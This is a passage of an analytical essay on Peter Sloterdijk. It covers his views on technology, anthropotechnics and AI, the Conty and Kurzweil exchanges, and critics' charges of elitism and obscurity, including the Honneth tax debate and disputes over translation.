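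Conty then turns the argument against Sloterdijk. In the Anthropocene, the proposed name for an age in which human activity alters the whole Earth, people have extended their breeding and remaking from themselves to the planet. Her examples include the ozone layer and mosquitoes that resist insect repellent. Sloterdijk welcomes the collapse of the boundary between nature and culture because he expects cooperation to replace domination. Conty thinks domination has instead spread to everything, and that without the boundary people lose the means to judge it. She also objects to his description of modernity as an "end time without end", in which people continually upgrade themselves, because rising temperatures, acidifying oceans and the loss of species suggest to her that there will be an end.

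Conty's claim that this may be the last era of life on Earth goes well beyond what climate scientists predict. She also describes culture as a sum of homeotechnologies, whereas Sloterdijk thinks nearly all technology so far has been the opposite, forcible kind. He can therefore agree with much of what she says about the past.

Sloterdijk also addressed the destruction. In *Infinite Mobilization* (German edition, 1989), he wrote that modern people had used the Earth as a stage and a storehouse, and would see themselves differently only when the play threatened to ruin the stage. He later called for an end to "cosmic carelessness" and for shared protection of human and nonhuman life, which he named co-immunism. In *Die Reue des Prometheus* ("The Remorse of Prometheus", 2023), a book on fire and energy, he argued for an "energetic pacifism" that would involve new political institutions, renewable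 power, food produced by microbes and small devices that turn everyday movements into electricity.

Conty's criticism that Sloterdijk is too confident still stands. The French philosopher Bernard Stiegler thought so too. He held that every technology is both a poison and a remedy, and accused Sloterdijk of hubris for seeing "existential opportunities" in the catastrophe. Ferreira de Barros and colleagues, who are sympathetic to Sloterdijk, admit that his idea of homeotechnology may be too vague and too optimistic. They suggest that the devices in his 2023 book make it more concrete, although he doesn't use the term for them there. The examples do make the idea less vague, but they do less to justify its optimism, since a country could run entirely on solar power and still clear its forests.

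### His place in the philosophy of technology

Ferreira de Barros and colleagues want Sloterdijk to count as a philosopher of technology, though he doesn't call himself one. Historians of the field usually contrast two approaches. Classic authors such as Heidegger, Jacques Ellul and Herbert Marcuse wrote about technology as a single force and were mostly gloomy about it. Don Ihde, Peter-Paul Verbeek and others then made the "empirical turn", studying particular technologies and how they affect people's lives.

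Sloterdijk doesn't fit well with either the classic or the empirical philosophers of technology. He writes about particular things, including ships, apartments, air conditioning and space stations, and he lacks the gloom of the classic authors. But he also asks how technical beings came to exist at all, a question the empirical philosophers tend to leave alone, and he looks for the answer in prehistory. Like Sloterdijk, Stiegler held that humans and technology arose together, though Stiegler was more concerned with time and Sloterdijk with space. The sociologist of science Bruno Latour regarded Sloterdijk as an ally in thinking about the climate.

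The case for including him depends partly on how his interpreters arrange his work. They find a coherent theory across it but grant that he has hardly ever addressed technology directly, and they leave detailed criticism to others. His main concept, anthropotechnics, is also limited by its breadth. It covers kinship rules, meditation, plastic surgery and table manners, and Sloterdijk can use it to show that all of these shape the people who take part in them. But a researcher who wants to know how a prenatal scan changes the way parents think about a pregnancy would still need to study prenatal scans specifically.

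### Artificial intelligence

AI is a minor theme in Sloterdijk's work. His most recent comments on it come from a long interview with the German business newspaper *Handelsblatt* in the summer of 2026, reprinted by News.at as *Sloterdijk* (2026). In their introduction, the interviewers list the effects of the AI revolution among the large subjects that occupy him, along with the weakness of democracy and the return of geopolitics. They add that he never gives in to an apocalyptic view of the world, but they don't describe a theory of AI. According to the summary under the headline, he explains how the technology companies could end up as losers of their own disruption. When the interviewers asked him to rank AI's effect on labour and capital among Germany's present worries, he began with the country's defeat in 1918.

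In an interview with The WorldPost in the mid-2010s, Sloterdijk called "artificial intelligence" a hybrid term for something long familiar. People put their intentions into tools, books and institutions, where those intentions survive almost independently of the people who had them and others can take them up. Hegel called this objective spirit. By this definition, a law code or a plough already contains artificial intelligence.

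The definition is a useful reminder of how much human work goes into any machine. But it suits a plough better than a modern AI system, because developers train such a system on data and often can't predict what it will do. If a machine's intelligence is only what its makers put there, it is hard to describe a machine that acts against their intentions, and such machines are a central worry in AI safety.

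Much of the interview concerns Ray Kurzweil, the American inventor who predicts a "singularity" in which human and machine intelligence merge. Sloterdijk calls this idea futuristic, monistic and elitist. Anthropotechnics, by contrast, describes something he says people have done for thousands of years in many cultures, and every individual inherits the freedom to go further. He thinks the singularity could only include a tiny group of exceptional people, although it is supposed to include all of humanity. He gives no argument for this forecast, which would depend heavily on the price of the technology.

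The interviewer also asked him about Kurzweil's claim that connecting our minds to the cloud, the information stored on the world's networked computers, would make people more diverse. Sloterdijk compared the cloud to a school, since both pass on the experience of earlier people. In a school, others decide what a pupil learns and tend to preserve what exists, whereas cloud users teach themselves more. Schools can never be certain that what they teach is worth knowing, and people who rely on a cloud are even less able to tell sense from nonsense. He also denied that there is only one cloud. He saw the twentieth century's conflict between rival ideologies returning as a "war of clouds", with digital propaganda. His remedy was to renew the idea of enlightenment.

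This picture is darker than "The Operable Man", where Sloterdijk hoped that people would learn to cooperate with intelligent machines instead of dominating them. He redefined evil there as the will to put others at a disadvantage in "cognitive competition", and expected that what is mainly evil would eliminate itself. Ansell-Pearson finds it naive to think that new technical systems have made every kind of mastery obsolete. A war of clouds looks much like cognitive competition, and Sloterdijk no longer suggested that it would end by itself.

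In *What is the Difference between a School and a Cloud?* (2019), Dubouclez builds a fuller argument from these remarks and from *You Must Change Your Life*. He begins by justifying AI. If humans have always made themselves by making tools, then building intelligent machines continues the process, and he even calls it our modern way of revealing ourselves as human beings. Dubouclez takes the premise about tools from Sloterdijk but draws the conclusion about AI himself. This justification is weaker than it sounds, because even if technology produced human beings, it doesn't follow that any particular new technology will be good for them.

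Dubouclez argues that education shows the limits of AI. Sloterdijk had discussed Jan Comenius, the seventeenth-century educator who regarded the whole world as a school and wanted schools to turn out well-formed people as reliably as an automaton. Anyone can learn from a global network at any time without a teacher, but Dubouclez argues that this does not by itself fulfil Comenius's plan, because information is only the raw material of knowledge and somebody has to work on it. Sloterdijk calls passive media consumption a negative training that leaves people less fit. Dubouclez concludes that AI should give learners both access to information and the means to criticise it.

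Dubouclez also fears that private companies such as Google and Facebook are taking over from schools and states while seeming to set learners free. Someone who uses a search engine can ask whatever she likes, but she does not know who ranked the answers, by what method or for what purpose. Dubouclez presents this as an interpretation of Sloterdijk's war of clouds, but in the interview Sloterdijk talks about propaganda and ideological blocs and does not name any technology company. The addition improves the argument, because it turns a general warning about nonsense into a question about who controls what people learn. Sloterdijk's renewed enlightenment would have to answer that question, but he has not said whether schools, states or users should provide the answer.

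## Are the charges of elitism, biopolitical ambiguity and obscurity fair?

Sloterdijk seldom says who should decide how to form human beings. Some critics believe he wants an elite to decide. Others complain that he raises questions about the control of births and bodies without answering them, or that he writes too obscurely for readers to tell what he is proposing.

### Selectors and selected

Della Torre (2020), in *Peter Sloterdijk's Technopolitics*, makes the most sweeping charge of elitism. She begins with Noah's Ark, which Sloterdijk discusses in *Spheres*, his three-volume work on the enclosed spaces people live in. After the flood, people can no longer trust nature as a good mother and must rely on shelters they build themselves, but only a few get on board. Della Torre concludes that Sloterdijk wants a society built like the Ark, in which a class of selectors uses technology to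 control or exclude everyone else. She also argues that he replaces ethics with technology and that, if people must do whatever they can do, nobody has grounds to object.

Much of her evidence consists of views that Sloterdijk only reports. When he writes that choosing the few seems a sacred necessity in every "fantasy of the Ark", and that this is hard to bear for anyone who hopes for universal salvation, he is describing a type of story. Della Torre also says he wants superhumans to control others through "an artful linking of ethics and genetics". In the lecture, this phrase describes what Zarathustra sees while walking among the small houses. Ordinary people have used ethics and genetics to breed themselves smaller, and no superhuman controls them.

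Della Torre treats Plato's ruler, who has "the royal knowledge of breeding", as Sloterdijk's own model. But Sloterdijk is explaining Plato here, and his lecture ends with nobody left to fill the role, which is where an advocate of such a ruler would be unlikely to stop. He isn't neutral, though. He credits Plato with seeing that people have unequal access to the knowledge that gives power, which educators and politicians usually overlook. A democrat could agree, but would probably then ask how to make access more equal, and Sloterdijk does not.

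On ethics, Della Torre can cite a passage where Sloterdijk does speak in his own name, arguing that people "cut a poor figure" when they leave selection to chance. This comes close to turning an ability into a duty. Still, someone can refuse to hide behind chance and openly decide not to use a technique. Sloterdijk also then calls for a codex, which would be pointless if everything possible were compulsory.

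Della Torre argues that Sloterdijk's whole project contradicts itself, because if his exercises never really free anyone from habit, no independent people remain to run the human zoo. A simpler explanation is that Sloterdijk was not designing a human zoo.

She also quotes the political scientist Jean-Pierre Couture's more modest judgement that Sloterdijk "neither is nor wants to be a theorist of equality". Couture thinks that Sloterdijk follows Nietzsche in setting the upward striving of heroic individuals against the levelling tendency of democracy. There is some support for this in the Elmau lecture and much more in his writing about taxes.

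### Gifts instead of taxes

On 10 June 2009, during the financial crisis, Sloterdijk published the essay "The Revolution of the Giving Hand" in the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung*. He called the welfare state a "fiscal kleptocracy" that had turned Germany into a "swamp of resentment", and intellectuals were still arguing about the essay six months later, according to RealClearWorld's *Germany's Welfare State Under Fire* (2010). In *The Grasping Hand*, an English essay on the same theme in City Journal, he added that governments were using public debt to take money from generations not yet born.

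Sloterdijk proposed replacing compulsory taxes with voluntary gifts. *Liberale Staatskritik in der Krise* (Nullmeier 2012) explains that donors would give to the state, which would pass the money on to people in need. Sloterdijk based the idea on a theory of motivation from his book *Rage and Time* (2006). He argued there that psychoanalysts had explained people by their desires and neglected *thymos*, a Greek word for the part of the soul that feels pride, anger and ambition. On this view, a rich person who is forced to pay tax loses the chance to be proud of giving.

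The philosopher Axel Honneth, then director of the Institute for Social Research in Frankfurt, the home of critical theory, replied in *Die Zeit* that September. In *Fataler Tiefsinn aus Karlsruhe*, Honneth (2009) objected that Sloterdijk never explains why the rich deserve what they have, since many of them inherited it or made it by speculation. He also argued that poorer people didn't need envy to demand redistribution, because they could appeal to two principles the middle classes had themselves proclaimed, that rewards should follow effort and that citizens are equals. Finally, he disputed Sloterdijk's history. Bismarck introduced Germany's welfare state from above, so the poor can hardly have set it up to rob the rich.

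Honneth was less fair elsewhere. He called the programme a "tax strike", although Sloterdijk wanted people to go on paying voluntarily. He also spent several paragraphs mocking Sloterdijk's readers in newspaper offices, banks and advertising agencies, which may help to explain the books' success but doesn't refute them. His main objection still holds, because an heir's feeling of humiliation at his tax bill would not show that he had a right to the money.

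Nullmeier points out that Sloterdijk's account of *thymos* combines the wish to become better at something with the wish to come first. A violinist can improve without making anyone else worse, whereas only one person can win a competition. Combining the two wishes allows Sloterdijk to treat success in the market as a sign of excellence. Nullmeier also objects that the gifts are one-sided. American graduates who donate to their university are returning something they received, but Sloterdijk's donors seem to owe nothing to the society that made their wealth possible.

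In *Stress and Freedom* (2011), Sloterdijk wrote that freedom is only another word for nobility, by which he meant a disposition to prefer what is better and more difficult. Nullmeier thinks nobody could build a democratic state on this idea. He quotes the philosopher Christoph Menke, who argues that Sloterdijk divides people into those who are willing to take up hard training and those who stay as they are, and no longer recognises the second group as equals.

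Sloterdijk could answer that birth excludes nobody, because anyone may begin to practise. Della Torre reasonably objects that people don't have equal opportunities to practise. The charge of elitism is therefore fair if it concerns character and effort. Sloterdijk admires people who strive, expects little from the rest and pays too little attention to how money and luck help people succeed. He did not propose a hereditary ruling class, and critics who find one in the Elmau lecture are attributing to him an idea from Plato or Nietzsche.

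### Rules nobody has written

Sloterdijk called for a codex at Elmau, but he said only that it would state openly what classical humanists had left unsaid, that human beings are a higher power over one another as well as friends. This is frank about education and medicine, but a doctor could not use it to decide what to refuse.

Manolache's *Tabloidizare filosofică* (2016) recounts that Sloterdijk, in a later afterword to the lecture, described the disputed passage as flagging a problem and stressed that he had asked about prenatal selection on the scale of the whole species. This is a good answer to journalists who accused him of having a programme, but a weaker one to readers who wanted to know what he thought the rules should be, since he had said himself that somebody needed to write them.

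In *Pflanzt euch höher*, published in the left-wing weekly *Jungle World* at the height of the scandal, Alexander Bogner (1999) argued that the newspapers had attacked the wrong thing. Sloterdijk's critics disliked his mystical tone and his talk of Plato and Nietzsche, but had no objection to the same ideas in plainer language. Bogner said that bioethicists had been promoting a modernised eugenics for years, justifying genetic improvement as the sum of many separate private choices, and that *Die Zeit* and *Der Spiegel* had regularly applauded. He thought nobody would have noticed if Sloterdijk had spoken only of "procreative autonomy".

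In the same issue, Tolmein (1999) complained in *Patentierte Trips und andere Manipulationen* that several current developments had not come up in the quarrel about Sloterdijk. Prenatal selection was already routine in industrial countries. Members of the governing Social Democrats had just blocked a planned parliamentary commission on bioethics. Since 1 September, the European Patent Office had accepted patents on genetically modified plants and animals.

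Neither of them was defending Sloterdijk. Bogner thought he was heading towards racial hygiene, and treated his phrase about the gloomy years after 1945 as an implicit rehabilitation of German fascism, though one phrase is weak evidence for that. Bogner's comparison with Peter Singer and Richard Hare, the moral philosophers whose position he says Sloterdijk shared, suggests that the press was inconsistent, but it does little to help Sloterdijk. Singer and Hare set out principles that others could examine and reject, while Sloterdijk's codex is much harder to argue with because it has no contents.

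Sloterdijk came nearest to a principle in his letter to Assheuer, where he distinguished between improving individuals and governing groups. Bogner found nothing original in this distinction. It also fails in an obvious case. If most couples who use embryo tests reject embryos with a certain kind of deafness, within a few generations there may be far fewer deaf people, and fewer schools and services for those who remain. The couples' private medical decisions would then have changed the group without anyone pursuing a policy for it. Sloterdijk should have noticed this, because it is a good example of the breeding "without breeder" he described at Elmau.

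In *Humanismo y biopolítica*, Mabel Moraña (2019), a scholar of Latin American culture, approaches Sloterdijk's biopolitics through his idea of immunity. The idea covers both the body's defences and the customs and institutions with which people protect themselves. Moraña stresses that he treats humanism as an immunological technology too. It protects a community of readers against barbarism, and in doing so separates them from people who cannot read or who read the wrong things. She compares this with Latin America, where colonisers imposed reading and writing in their own language, and where later literacy campaigns reproduced hierarchies of class and race while promising to remove them.

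Moraña's history is useful because it provides a specific case of Sloterdijk's general claim about schooling. Her definition of anthropotechnics as the planning of society from a eugenic and immunological perspective is less helpful, since it hardly fits the monks and acrobats of *You Must Change Your Life*, who mostly work on themselves. But she identifies a real difficulty with immunity as a political idea, which is that someone has to decide who belongs to the protected group. Sloterdijk's later "co-immunism" is meant to include everyone, but he does not explain who would settle conflicts among those it protects.

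So this charge is also largely fair, but it would be unfair to infer that he was hiding a eugenic programme. He ridiculed the breeding of supermen when interviewers asked him about it, and he seems to have been more interested in the question than in the rules.

### Choice or vote

English readers of Sloterdijk also face differing translations. Where he discusses people who refuse to use their new power over births, one English translation refers to something suspicious in "the power of the vote", while the 2017 translation, which Della Torre quotes, has "an unease in the power of choice". The German phrase is *ein Unbehagen in der Macht der Wahl*.

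*Wahl* can mean either a choice or an election. The rest of the sentence shows that Sloterdijk meant a choice, because it describes people who refuse to exercise the power of selection (*Selektionsmacht*) that they have in fact acquired. *Unbehagen*, the word Freud used in the German title of *Civilization and Its Discontents*, means discomfort more than suspicion.

The difference matters politically because a reader who finds "vote" will think that Sloterdijk distrusts democracy, as Assheuer had alleged. With "choice", he is saying that people will feel uncomfortable deciding which children to have, and that some will want to give the power back. The 2017 version has a different problem a line earlier, where people become selectors "without having to be voluntarily thrust" into the role. In German, Sloterdijk says more simply that they need not have pushed themselves into it on purpose.

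The German is clear enough in both places, so the translators are at fault. Sloterdijk is responsible for another kind of obscurity, because he moves between his own voice and other people's, and even careful readers disagree about when he is serious. Van Tuinen, who admires him, thinks the call for a codex was ironic, while Della Torre takes it as part of a plan for society. In his afterword, according to Manolache, Sloterdijk blamed "false readers" and the explosive effect of quoting out of context. He was right about much of the press, but he could have prevented some of the confusion by saying which views were Plato's and which were his own.

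He has also defended exaggeration as a legitimate philosophical method. He does so in an essay on "critical and exaggerated theory" in *Not Saved*, which discusses Theodor Adorno, the leading critical theorist of the generation before Habermas. Adorno and Max Horkheimer had written that only exaggeration is true. An exaggeration can make people notice something they have stopped seeing, but they also need some idea of how much to discount it. The tax dispute shows what can go wrong. After two years of argument about kleptocracy, little remained of Sloterdijk's proposal except a new name for taxes. Nullmeier notes that in December 2011 Sloterdijk told *Handelsblatt* that the gift could be obligatory, and that the state could describe its tax revenue as gifts from citizens.

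### Academic neglect and public fame

Norman Schultz thinks Sloterdijk's way of writing has kept him from getting a fair hearing. In *The Controversy about Sloterdijk's "Rules for the Human Zoo"*, Schultz (2020) argues that philosophers have consistently ignored Sloterdijk because they accused him of promoting fascist ideas and said his method fell below academic standards. Schultz sees a larger disagreement behind the complaint about method. Some philosophers, including many in the Continental tradition, work with formal arguments, while Sloterdijk thinks in figures of speech and experiments with other forms of expression. Schultz regards him as an integral part of contemporary philosophy.

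There is evidence that Sloterdijk has been neglected, but "consistently ignored" goes too far. Manolache cites an earlier piece in which Schultz found a single, incomplete reference to Sloterdijk in a handbook on Habermas. Nullmeier reports that social scientists consider his essays not *satisfaktionsfähig*, a duelling term for an opponent whose challenge a gentleman need not accept. However, *Sloterdijk Now*, a collection of scholarly essays edited by Stuart Elden, appeared in 2012, and his Collège de France CV (2023) lists several French translations published between 1997 and 2003.

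Schultz also says that Sloterdijk significantly influenced Habermas's theory. Habermas certainly had the 1999 debate in mind in *The Future of Human Nature*. Manolache points out that Habermas's notes to the passage on self-styled Nietzscheans refer to *Die Zeit*'s dossier on the debate. This shows that Sloterdijk provoked Habermas, but not that he influenced his thinking.

Schultz is right that a metaphor can serve a philosophical purpose. Sloterdijk's images of spheres and shelters draw attention to the surroundings people need to live at all, perhaps better than a list of premises would. But he also makes ordinary claims about history and politics, and a figurative style doesn't exempt these from criticism. Honneth could check Sloterdijk's account of the welfare state without first deciding what kind of philosophy it belonged to.

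Sloterdijk has rarely lacked attention outside the universities. In March 2026, the month Habermas died, he published a book on Machiavelli and modern authoritarian rulers, with Donald Trump dressed as Cesare Borgia on the cover. He then spent three months discussing it around Germany. In an interview reprinted by News.at, he said it had sold more than 35,000 copies by the summer. Shortly before the interview, he had given a speech on Victor Hugo at the Panthéon in Paris, an honour few Germans have received. The interviewers mention a recent complaint in *Die Zeit* that German debate has lacked an intellectual centre since the deaths of Habermas and the writer Hans Magnus Enzensberger, and add that not much is left apart from Sloterdijk.

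This is good evidence of his fame, though interviewers have reason to emphasize their guest's importance. It does not settle the academic complaints about his method, because a book with unsound arguments can still sell well. Sloterdijk seemed unsure how well people had understood him. He told the interviewers he was surprised how selectively readers took in his work, absorbing only the pages that suited what they already thought.
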